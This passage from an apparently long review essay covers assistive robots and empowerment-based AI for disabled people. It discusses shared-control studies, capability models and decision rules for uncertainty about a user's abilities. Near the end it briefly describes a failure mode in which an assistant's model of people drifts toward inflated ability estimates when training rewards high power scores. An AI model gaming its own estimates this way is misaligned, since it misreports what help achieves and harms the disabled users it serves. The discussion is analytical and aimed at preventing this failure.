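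Ye and colleagues then tested a washing robot on one real person, whose body dimensions resembled those of a simulated woman with a spinal cord injury. The robot succeeded in four of five trials. Similar body size doesn't show whether the simulator has the woman's strength or range of movement right. *GenPHRI* (2026), which describes a newer simulation system, notes that some dressing controllers have transferred from simulation to real use, but that each task still takes a lot of work to set up. Clinical data from disabled people have improved the simulated bodies, but these experiments provide little evidence about how well the robots would assist the people those bodies represent.

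### Shared control with disabled users

Trials with disabled people show how much their preferences can differ from what would score best on a measure of performance. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, asked 24 wheelchair users at a trade fair to fetch objects with a robot arm. The system suggested directions of movement, and the user chose among them and moved the arm. Everyone completed the task. The researchers also asked how much automation people wanted, from 0 (none) to 10 (full autonomy). The most common answer was 5, most others were lower, and nobody chose the highest levels. People said they valued being independent of technical devices, though they agreed that some automation would help.

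Previous experience affected people's performance in ways that a diagnosis would not predict. Two participants who already steered their wheelchairs with head movements and smart glasses had the least difficulty. People who were used to controlling a robot arm with an ordinary joystick struggled, because the suggested movements didn't follow the fixed directions they knew.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, studied a robot arm that can act by itself on camera images and a written instruction. They compared direct control with three kinds of assistance. With takeover, the robot acts alone until the person gives a command, and then the person has full control of the arm's movement. With equal blending, the person's command and the robot's each count for half, so a person who pushes directly against an equally strong robot command goes nowhere. With agreement-based sharing, the robot's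 share depends on the angle $\theta$ between the two commands:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

The person has 99.75% of the control when they push directly against the robot, half when they push at right angles to it, and 0.25% when they push in the same direction.

Thirteen able-bodied people succeeded in 34.5% of attempts with direct control of a real arm, and in 64.3% to 77.4% with assistance. The robot alone managed 8.3%. The researchers also tested a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who used large joysticks and buttons that he could operate with his shoulders and had a lot of experience with robot arms. In simulation, assistance raised his success rate by 8.3% and cut his times by 16.9%. On the real arm, it cut his times by 15.5% and left his success rate unchanged. He nevertheless ranked direct control first in both settings. The table gives workload ratings from 0 to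 100, where lower is better:

| Control | Able-bodied group, real arm | Man with quadriplegia, real arm | Man with quadriplegia, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 53.8 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| Takeover | 36.2 | 36.7 | 25.0 |
| Equal blending | 38.5 | 44.2 | 68.3 |
| Agreement-based | 41.2 | 40.0 | 28.3 |

On the real arm, he found direct control about half as demanding as the able-bodied group did, so assistance had less workload to reduce. Zhou and colleagues, who had not trained him with the assistance, suggest that his expertise explains the result. But in simulation, he preferred direct control even to the kinds of assistance he found less demanding, so workload can't be the whole explanation.

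One man's ratings don't show what disabled people in general prefer, but others feel the same way. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Gopinath and colleagues of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some chose to keep control even though they performed worse. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) questions the common assumption that people want more help whenever it improves their results, and lets users set the robot's share of control.

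These studies measured success, time, workload and preference, but not empowerment. People's influence over the arm could have fallen even while their success rate rose, because the robot supplied part of the movement.

### Fitting the model to one person

Some researchers adjust the robot's share of control to the individual. Atan, Bharadwaj and Jiang (2024), in *Assistive Control of Robot Arms via Adaptive Shared Autonomy*, argue that assistance should account for a user's preference, physical capability and expertise. *Adaptive Shared Autonomy for Assistive Robotic Manipulation* outlines their follow-up method, which infers the user's skill and divides control accordingly. A rule that gave experts more control would have suited the man in the SAPS study, but one that gave more help to people with more severe injuries would not.

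An assistant may need a lot of data to measure skill directly. To choose between the eight small controls and the two large ones, it must know whether the person's slip rate is above or below about 0.37. If the true rate is 0.1, ten attempts are enough to tell which 99% of the time. If it is 0.3, the assistant needs about 160 attempts to be about as sure, and by then the person may be tired enough to slip more often. Goldau and colleagues recorded one to four attempts per person with the main device, depending on what each could manage.

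*GRACE* (Liu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reduces the burden by using scores that occupational therapists already collect to predict which arm positions a person can reach. The data came from 11 people aged between 20 and 30, who wore resistance bands to imitate limitations such as those common after a stroke. For people who weren't in its training data, the model predicted reach better than a single model for everyone did. But the researchers found no evidence that it could distinguish between people imitating the same condition, so each person's prediction was still close to an average for that condition.

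Even so, this helped a robot decide where to hand over an object. Five of the participants put the bands back on and tried the system with a real robot. They grasped the object more often than when the robot assumed that everyone could reach within a 30 cm radius, which overestimated their reach. They also had a stronger sense of using their own abilities than when it assumed a 10 cm radius, which left them too little to do.

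Fitting the controls to one person can also mean removing some of them. Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, gave a man with quadriplegia a robot to use at home for 12 days. He controlled it through sleeves that detected muscle signals in his forearms when he attempted a gesture, even if his hand hardly moved. With five gestures on each hand, the system correctly recognised about 91% of gestures on the left but only 77% on the right. The researchers reduced the right hand to three gestures, and accuracy on that hand rose to 98%.

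We can convert these figures to bits with the formula for the control panel, assuming evenly spread errors. The right hand went from 1.07 bits per gesture to 1.42, so removing two options increased what the man could convey. The left hand had 1.70 bits with five gestures, more than the 1.58 that three perfectly recognised gestures would allow. The best number of options therefore differed between his two hands. The system could distinguish up to ten gestures from a second man, whose injury was less severe.

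Yang and colleagues also retrained the model about twice a day, usually because a sleeve had shifted or the electrodes' contact with the skin had changed. One day, after a night without sleep, the man seemed to miss several prompts. An assistant that measured only accuracy might record the drop in either case as a loss of ability. If accuracy recovers after someone adjusts the sleeve, the man's ability has not changed.

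The convexity result also applies to one person's good and bad hours. Many people with Parkinson's disease move more easily while their medication is working than when it wears off. Suppose someone uses a two-way switch with a slip rate of 5% for half the day and 40% for the other half. Their empowerment is 0.71 bits in the good hours and 0.03 in the bad ones, or 0.37 on average. A model that uses the average slip rate for the whole day gives 0.23 bits. It would also offer the same help at every hour, which is too much while the medication is working. An assistant can keep two models instead of one if the person is willing to share their medication schedule.

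Tao, Qiao and colleagues point out in *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* that current methods often depend on costly expert demonstrations and stay fixed after training. Such a method can't adapt when what the person can do changes, even if it fitted them well at first.

### Starting from what a person can do

In 2011, Jacob Wobbrock and colleagues proposed ability-based design, which starts from what a person can do instead of what they lack compared with a typical user. If someone performs poorly, the designer should change the system rather than the person. They also recommend that systems measure people's performance, account for their situation, and let them inspect and override any adaptation. One of their examples is SUPPLE, a program that timed people as they pointed, clicked and dragged, then generated the screen layout it predicted they could use fastest. People with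 motor impairments worked faster and made fewer errors with these layouts than with the standard ones.

For a capability model, this means building the list of actions from observation. If a designer started with a typical hand and removed the movements lost to a spinal cord injury, the man in the home study might have no gestures left. Starting from his muscle signals gave him five gestures on one side and three on the other. As described earlier, observation can still miss abilities that a person has never had reason to use.

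Disability scholars have a more basic objection to any list of abilities that describes only the body. In the 1970s, British activists distinguished impairment, a feature of the body, from disability, which they attributed to the way society treats people with impairments. This view became known as the social model. Rosemarie Garland-Thomson later described disability as a "misfit" between a body and its surroundings, which changing either one can remove. For example, adding a ramp to a building with steps can let a wheelchair user enter without any change to their body.

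Engineers can misjudge what a person can do when they analyse real tasks. *Persona-Based Process Design for Assistive Human-Robot Workplaces for Persons with Disabilities* (2026) describes a two-person team that invented seven workers with different impairments and asked which steps of a box-folding job each could do. The team often began by judging too many steps impossible, then gave the robot less work after discussion. In a few cases, moving an item or a tool made a step accessible. The interface matters too. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, a pilot study with eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) found that measures of how people controlled a robot arm depended on which interface they used.

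An assistant that stores "cannot open doors" as a fact about a resident will therefore miss useful ways to help. Suppose three rooms open off a hall, all the doors have round knobs, and the resident's grip is too weak to turn them. The resident can only stay where they are, so their empowerment is 0 bits. Fitting lever handles would let them reach any of four places, raising it to 2 bits, but the assistant would calculate no gain because it models the resident as unable to open doors.

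The model should still include the body. Suppose the resident can apply 10 newtons of force to a handle, and the latch needs a torque of 0.5 newton-metres. They produce 0.25 newton-metres at the edge of a knob with a radius of 2.5 cm, and 1 newton-metre at the end of a 10 cm lever. An assistant that stores the force and the dimensions of the handle can predict that the lever will work before anyone buys one. The World Health Organization's classification of disability makes a similar distinction between capacity, which is what a person can do in a standard environment, and performance, which is what they do in their own environment.

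The sociologist Tom Shakespeare has criticised strong versions of the social model of disability because some limits, such as pain and fatigue, remain in any surroundings, however well designed. A system that attributed every failure to the environment would keep making changes such as fitting new handles, even when the person needed rest.

Surroundings also include other people. Cynthia Bennett, Erin Brady and Stacy Branham argued in 2018 that assistive technology should support interdependence as well as independence, because disabled people often get things done with others. A resident may get through a heavy door by asking a neighbour to open it. If the assistant models only the resident, it will calculate no loss of empowerment from moving them to a flat that the neighbour doesn't pass.

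## Choosing help when the person's ability is uncertain

Even after watching, testing and asking, an assistant will often be left with a range of possible abilities instead of a single figure. Suppose it knows only that a person's β is somewhere between 2 and 4, and it has to decide how many options to offer them. With ζ = 2, the earlier menu formula gives a best length of about 6 options at one end of the range and 54 at the other. The table gives the person's goal-attainment power in bits:

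| Menu | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 options | 1.09 | 1.94 | 2.33 | 1.47 |
| 18 options | 0.72 | 2.40 | 3.39 | 0.41 |
| 54 options | −0.31 | 2.03 | 3.80 | 1.40 |

### Worst case, smallest loss or average

A cautious designer might maximise the power that the person is sure to have:

$$\max_k \min_\beta W_\beta(k)$$

On any menu with more than one option, a person with a higher β picks the right option more often. Power is therefore always lowest at β = 2, so this worst-case rule gives everyone the 6-option menu that suits the least able person in the range. A person with β = 4 loses 1.47 bits under this rule.

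The designer could instead minimise the largest loss, where the loss is the gap between the chosen menu and the best menu for that person:

$$\min_k \max_\beta \big[\max_j W_\beta(j) - W_\beta(k)\big]$$

Decision theorists call this minimax regret. By the earlier loss formula, a menu three times too long loses as many bits as one three times too short. The safest length is therefore the geometric mean of the two best lengths, $\sqrt{6.39 \times 53.60}$, or about 18.5. Menus of 18 and 19 options are nearly tied, and neither loses more than about 0.4 bits for anyone in the range.

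Averaging requires a prior, a probability for each possible β. If β is either 2 or 4 with even odds, the average power also peaks at the geometric mean. An assistant that is 90% sure of β = 2 would offer 8 options, and one that is 90% sure of β = 4 would offer 45. If the second assistant is wrong, the person loses 1.2 bits. An assistant with no reason to favor any value still has to choose which quantity to spread the probability evenly over. Spreading it over β from 2 to 4 gives 19 options, but spreading it over the best menu lengths from 6 to 54 gives about 27.

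There are also rules between averaging and the worst case. Heitzig and Potham include an aversion to uncertainty in their objective, so that bad possibilities count for more than good ones. They designed it for uncertainty about how events will unfold, with a single model of the person, but it can also cover uncertainty about β. For one person and one decision, with their parameters set to 1, the assistant would maximise

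$$-\log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[2^{-W}\big]$$

With even odds on β = 2 and β = 4, this gives 10 options. As the aversion to uncertainty grows, the number of options falls towards the worst-case value of 6.

Pessimism about a person's ability does harm of its own. If the assistant can't rule out that the person chooses at random (β = 0), the worst-case rule offers only one option, which leaves the person no choice. A person with β = 4 then loses 3.80 bits. Under the smallest-loss rule, the person would get four options and lose at most 2 bits.

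The rules also lead to different control panels. Suppose the person's slip rate is either 0.1 or 0.5. An assistant using the worst-case rule would install two large controls. One using the smallest-loss rule would install eight small ones, because its largest possible loss would be 0.40 bits with eight controls and 1.25 bits with two. An assistant that averaged over the two slip rates would also install eight, unless it was more than about 76% sure that the rate was 0.5.

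Worst-case reasoning makes more sense when a mistake could injure someone. A count of the person's options doesn't include injuries, such as a burn from a gas hob, so a designer has to account for them separately.

### The best guaranteed information

The same worst-case idea can be applied to empowerment itself. Engineers sometimes have to send messages through a channel that they know only to be one of several. They call this a compound channel, and David Blackwell, Leo Breiman and Aram Thomasian worked out its capacity in 1959. If θ stands for one possible model of the person, the compound capacity is

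$$C_{\text{compound}} = \max_{p(a)} \min_{\theta} I_\theta(A;S)$$

The compound capacity is the most information that a single way of choosing actions is certain to convey, whichever model is true. In the wheelchair example, where one user has reversed the switch, the pooled model gave 0 bits, but the compound capacity is 1 bit because pushing left and right equally often conveys 1 bit with either wiring. This assumes the wiring stays the same from one push to the next.

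In the kitchen with four shelves, each of the two possible residents can reach a different pair. To get their full 1.58 bits, a resident must try each of their own shelves a third of the time. One set of probabilities can't do this for both residents, because the four probabilities would add up to more than one. The best compromise is to try every shelf a quarter of the time, which guarantees either resident 1.5 bits.

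This guarantee can be far too strict. Suppose a panel has twenty buttons, and each of ten possible users can press a different two of them. Each user has 1.58 bits, counting pressing nothing as an outcome, but the compound capacity is only 0.57. The formula requires one way of choosing actions for all ten users, as if the person didn't know which buttons they could press. This is reasonable on someone's first day with a new prosthetic hand. Once they know what they can do, the better guarantee is the lowest of the individual capacities:

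$$\min_{\theta} \max_{p(a)} I_\theta(A;S)$$

For the panel and for the kitchen, this is 1.58 bits.

Both guarantees fail if the list of possible people includes someone who can't act at all. Every arrangement of the room then scores zero, and the assistant has no reason to prefer any of them. A designer could drop very unlikely models from the list, but that again requires a prior.

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to compute a person's empowerment across several models of that person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate everything under one given model of behaviour. Their inequalities hold for any such model, so an assistant could calculate the lower bound $B$ for each candidate model and use the smallest value. Ellis and colleagues tested their coding assistant with two simulated programmers, but selected its training text using one estimate of what a programmer would type next.

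### Losing confidence after a surprise

None of these rules says how to narrow the range. One approach is to keep several values of β and update their probabilities after each action. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small drone flying near a person on foot. The drone assumed that the person was walking to a known place by the most direct route. After each step, it applied Bayes' rule:

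$$b_{t+1}(\beta) \propto P(\text{step} \mid \beta)\; b_t(\beta)$$

Here $b_t(\beta)$ is the probability the drone gives to each value of β at time $t$. About ten values of β were enough. Between steps, the drone evened out these probabilities slightly, so older steps gradually counted for less.

In a simplified example, the person can step in four directions, the predicted direction is worth one unit more than each of the others, and the drone starts by giving β = 1 and β = 5 equal probability. A single step in an unexpected direction cuts the probability of β = 5 from 50% to about 4%, and five expected steps are then needed to bring it back to 50%. When β is low, the drone predicts that the person could go almost anywhere, so it leaves more room.

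Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to three versions of a simulated drone. One version updated β, and the other two fixed it at 0.05 and 10. All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about. In another test, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. When people headed for an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but updating β saved several seconds.

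Always distrusting the model was therefore neither the safest policy nor the fastest. The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, and the experiment measured distance and travel time, not empowerment.

Fisac and colleagues treat β as confidence in the model, not as a property of the person. Someone who steps around a spill may move in a way the model didn't predict, but they are still walking sensibly. An empowering assistant's menu formula, however, uses β as a measure of ability. If a surprise lowered the estimate from 3 to 1, the assistant would cut the menu from 19 options to 2, and a person whose β was really 5 would lose 4.2 bits. After a surprise, the assistant should instead widen the range of abilities it considers possible. With β anywhere from 1 to 5, the smallest-loss rule gives about 16 options and loses at most 1.5 bits.

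### Keeping a belief about biases

When a person's errors are systematic, the assistant can learn their particular bias instead of a general level of reliability. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski built an assistant that starts without knowing what a person wants or which biases they have. It suggests actions and learns from the person's responses. The simulated person first picks their own action, then decides whether to switch to the suggested one. Both choices follow the Boltzmann rule, with a separate β for the second, which is easier because it involves only two actions.

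The assistant plans by repeatedly sampling a possible person from its current beliefs and simulating how they would respond. The simulations also track how its beliefs would change, so the assistant can value a suggestion partly for what the response would reveal about the person. It would learn little from a suggestion that everyone would accept.

In one task, the simulated person planned a day trip from 100 possible stops. About half of the simulated people had an anchoring bias, which made them refuse to consider any stop more than 500 metres from their current route. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking the person is equally likely to have this bias or not, and suggests a museum 800 metres from the route that an unbiased person would accept three times in four. If the person refuses, the chance that they have the bias rises to 80%. An assistant that didn't model the bias would conclude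 that the person dislikes museums.

Over 75 simulated trips, people who had made at least 18 decisions got better plans with this assistant than with any of the automated alternatives. De Peuter and Kaski also tested one assistant that assumed everyone had the anchoring bias and another that assumed nobody did. The assistant that learned about each person's bias did better than both after 11 decisions.

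The other task was to manage stocks of three products for 50 steps, with people who overestimated or underestimated demand. The table gives the average reward over 20 simulated runs:

| Kind of help | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Watches the person, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Acts alone, but hands back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Gives advice | 185.5 |
| Gives advice or acts | 175.0 |
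| Acts alone, knowing what the person wants | 187.6 |

An assistant that only gave advice did nearly as well as one that already knew what the person wanted. De Peuter and Kaski think this is largely because people can ignore bad suggestions, whereas a bad action takes effect at once. People lose that protection if they tend to accept bad advice, or follow it only halfway, as at the two forks described earlier.

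The simulated people also behaved exactly as the assistant's model allowed, so the study didn't test a wrong model of the person. De Peuter and Kaski consider a perfect model unlikely because humans are so complex. The study measured reward rather than empowerment and included no real people, so its evidence for an empowering assistant is indirect. It does show that an assistant can learn what someone wants and how they are biased at the same time, as long as its model includes that bias.

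### What questions and trials cost the person

Testing what a person can do is only worthwhile if they gain more from the result than they lose by taking the test. If β is equally likely to be 2 or 4, offering 18 options gives the person an average of 0.39 fewer bits per use than choosing the number of options with β known. A test that revealed β but took up time worth 4 bits to the person would make up for that loss after 11 uses. This might be justified for a menu they use every day, but not for one in a hotel room.

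Ordinary use can replace the test. With 18 options, a person with β = 4 picks the right one 76% of the time, and a person with β = 2 does so 30% of the time. After ten uses, the assistant can tell from the number of correct picks which person it is helping about 94% of the time. The two success rates differ by 46 percentage points with 18 options, but by only 32 with 6 options and 39 with 54, so the menu with the smallest possible loss is also the most informative of the three. The assistant needs some way to recognise a wrong pick, such as seeing the person undo it.

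Questions can burden a person in ways that are hard to measure. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that doesn't rely on asking questions, because an interruption can break a programmer's concentration. The burden varies between people, and it may be greatest for those whose abilities the assistant knows least about, such as someone who types with their eyes.

A trial is safer if the person can stop it. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) models a machine that proposes each action and a person who either allows it or takes some trouble to override it. In its example, a passenger asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant but won't be able to resist a doughnut shop on the way. A car that has learned this can take a slightly longer route that avoids the shop. The passenger will allow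 the detour if the time saved by refusing isn't worth the trouble of taking over. In simulations, the machine inferred such limits and steered people towards better decisions when their incentives allowed it.

The effort needed to override the assistant also limits the harm a mistaken belief can do. If taking over is as much trouble as a three-minute delay, a passenger who notices a mistake will put up with a loss of up to three minutes before stepping in. That limit is much higher for someone who finds the controls hard to use. An assistant that is unsure of a person's abilities should therefore make overriding easy before it starts experimenting. Easy overriding also matters in the doughnut example, because the detour makes it harder for the passenger to get a doughnut, and an assistant that has misjudged them will have hidden an option they wanted.

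### Why the highest estimate is often too high

In the earlier example of ten new kitchen arrangements, the estimate that the assistant acted on was 0.77 bits too high on average. An estimate can be the highest because the option is good or because the error happened to be positive, so picking the highest favours both good options and positive errors. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The overestimate grows with the number of arrangements the assistant considers, and would be 0.28 bits with two and 1.25 bits with a hundred.

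The remedy is to pull each estimate $x$ towards what is typical, and to pull uncertain estimates further:

$$\hat{x} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - m)$$

Here $m$ is the average true value of such arrangements, $\tau$ is how much their true values vary, and $\sigma$ is the size of the error in the estimate. Suppose $m$ is 2 bits and $\tau$ is 0.3. A familiar arrangement estimated at 2.3 bits with an error of 0.1 is corrected to 2.27 bits. A new one estimated at 2.6 bits with an error of 0.5 is corrected to 2.16, so the assistant should keep the familiar one. Averaging over a correct prior makes this correction automatically, which is a reason to average, but if the prior is wrong, the correction will be wrong too.

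The soft choice that Heitzig and Potham recommend partly protects the person from the assistant's overestimates. Their assistant favours high scores, to a degree set by $\beta_r$, but doesn't always take the highest. Suppose nine familiar arrangements are worth 2 bits each, and the assistant estimates a new one at 2.5 bits when it is really worth 1. Always taking the highest score would leave the person with 1 bit. With $\beta_r = 4$, the assistant chooses the new arrangement only 31% of the time, and the person has 1.69 bits on average. But if the new arrangement really is worth 2.5 bits, the soft choice gives the person only 2.15 bits on average.

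Soft choice treats a well-tested estimate and a guess alike if their scores are equal. It also becomes less likely to pick the best action as the assistant considers more alternatives. With $\beta_r = 4$ and a hundred alternatives that are each one bit worse than the best, the assistant picks the best only 14% of the time. However, occasional unexpected choices give the assistant new information, which Heitzig and Potham mention as another reason for some randomness.

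Choosing softly offers little protection against an error that raises every score. Heitzig and Potham's warning about "wishful thinking" concerns such errors, which could arise while the assistant learns its model of people. If the assistant comes to assume β = 4 for a person with β = 2, its estimate for a menu of six rises from 1.09 to 2.33 bits, although nothing has improved for the person. If training rewards the model of the person for high estimates of power, the model will drift toward higher β.

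Designers can reduce the risk by training that model only to predict what people do and keeping the reward for power out of its training. This doesn't remove the risk entirely, because the assistant's help affects which behaviour it observes, as it does when menus are too short. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the general problem that predictions can influence what they predict, and suggest asking the model counterfactual questions as a possible remedy. They also call for independent teams to try to make the whole system fail, including its model of human behaviour.
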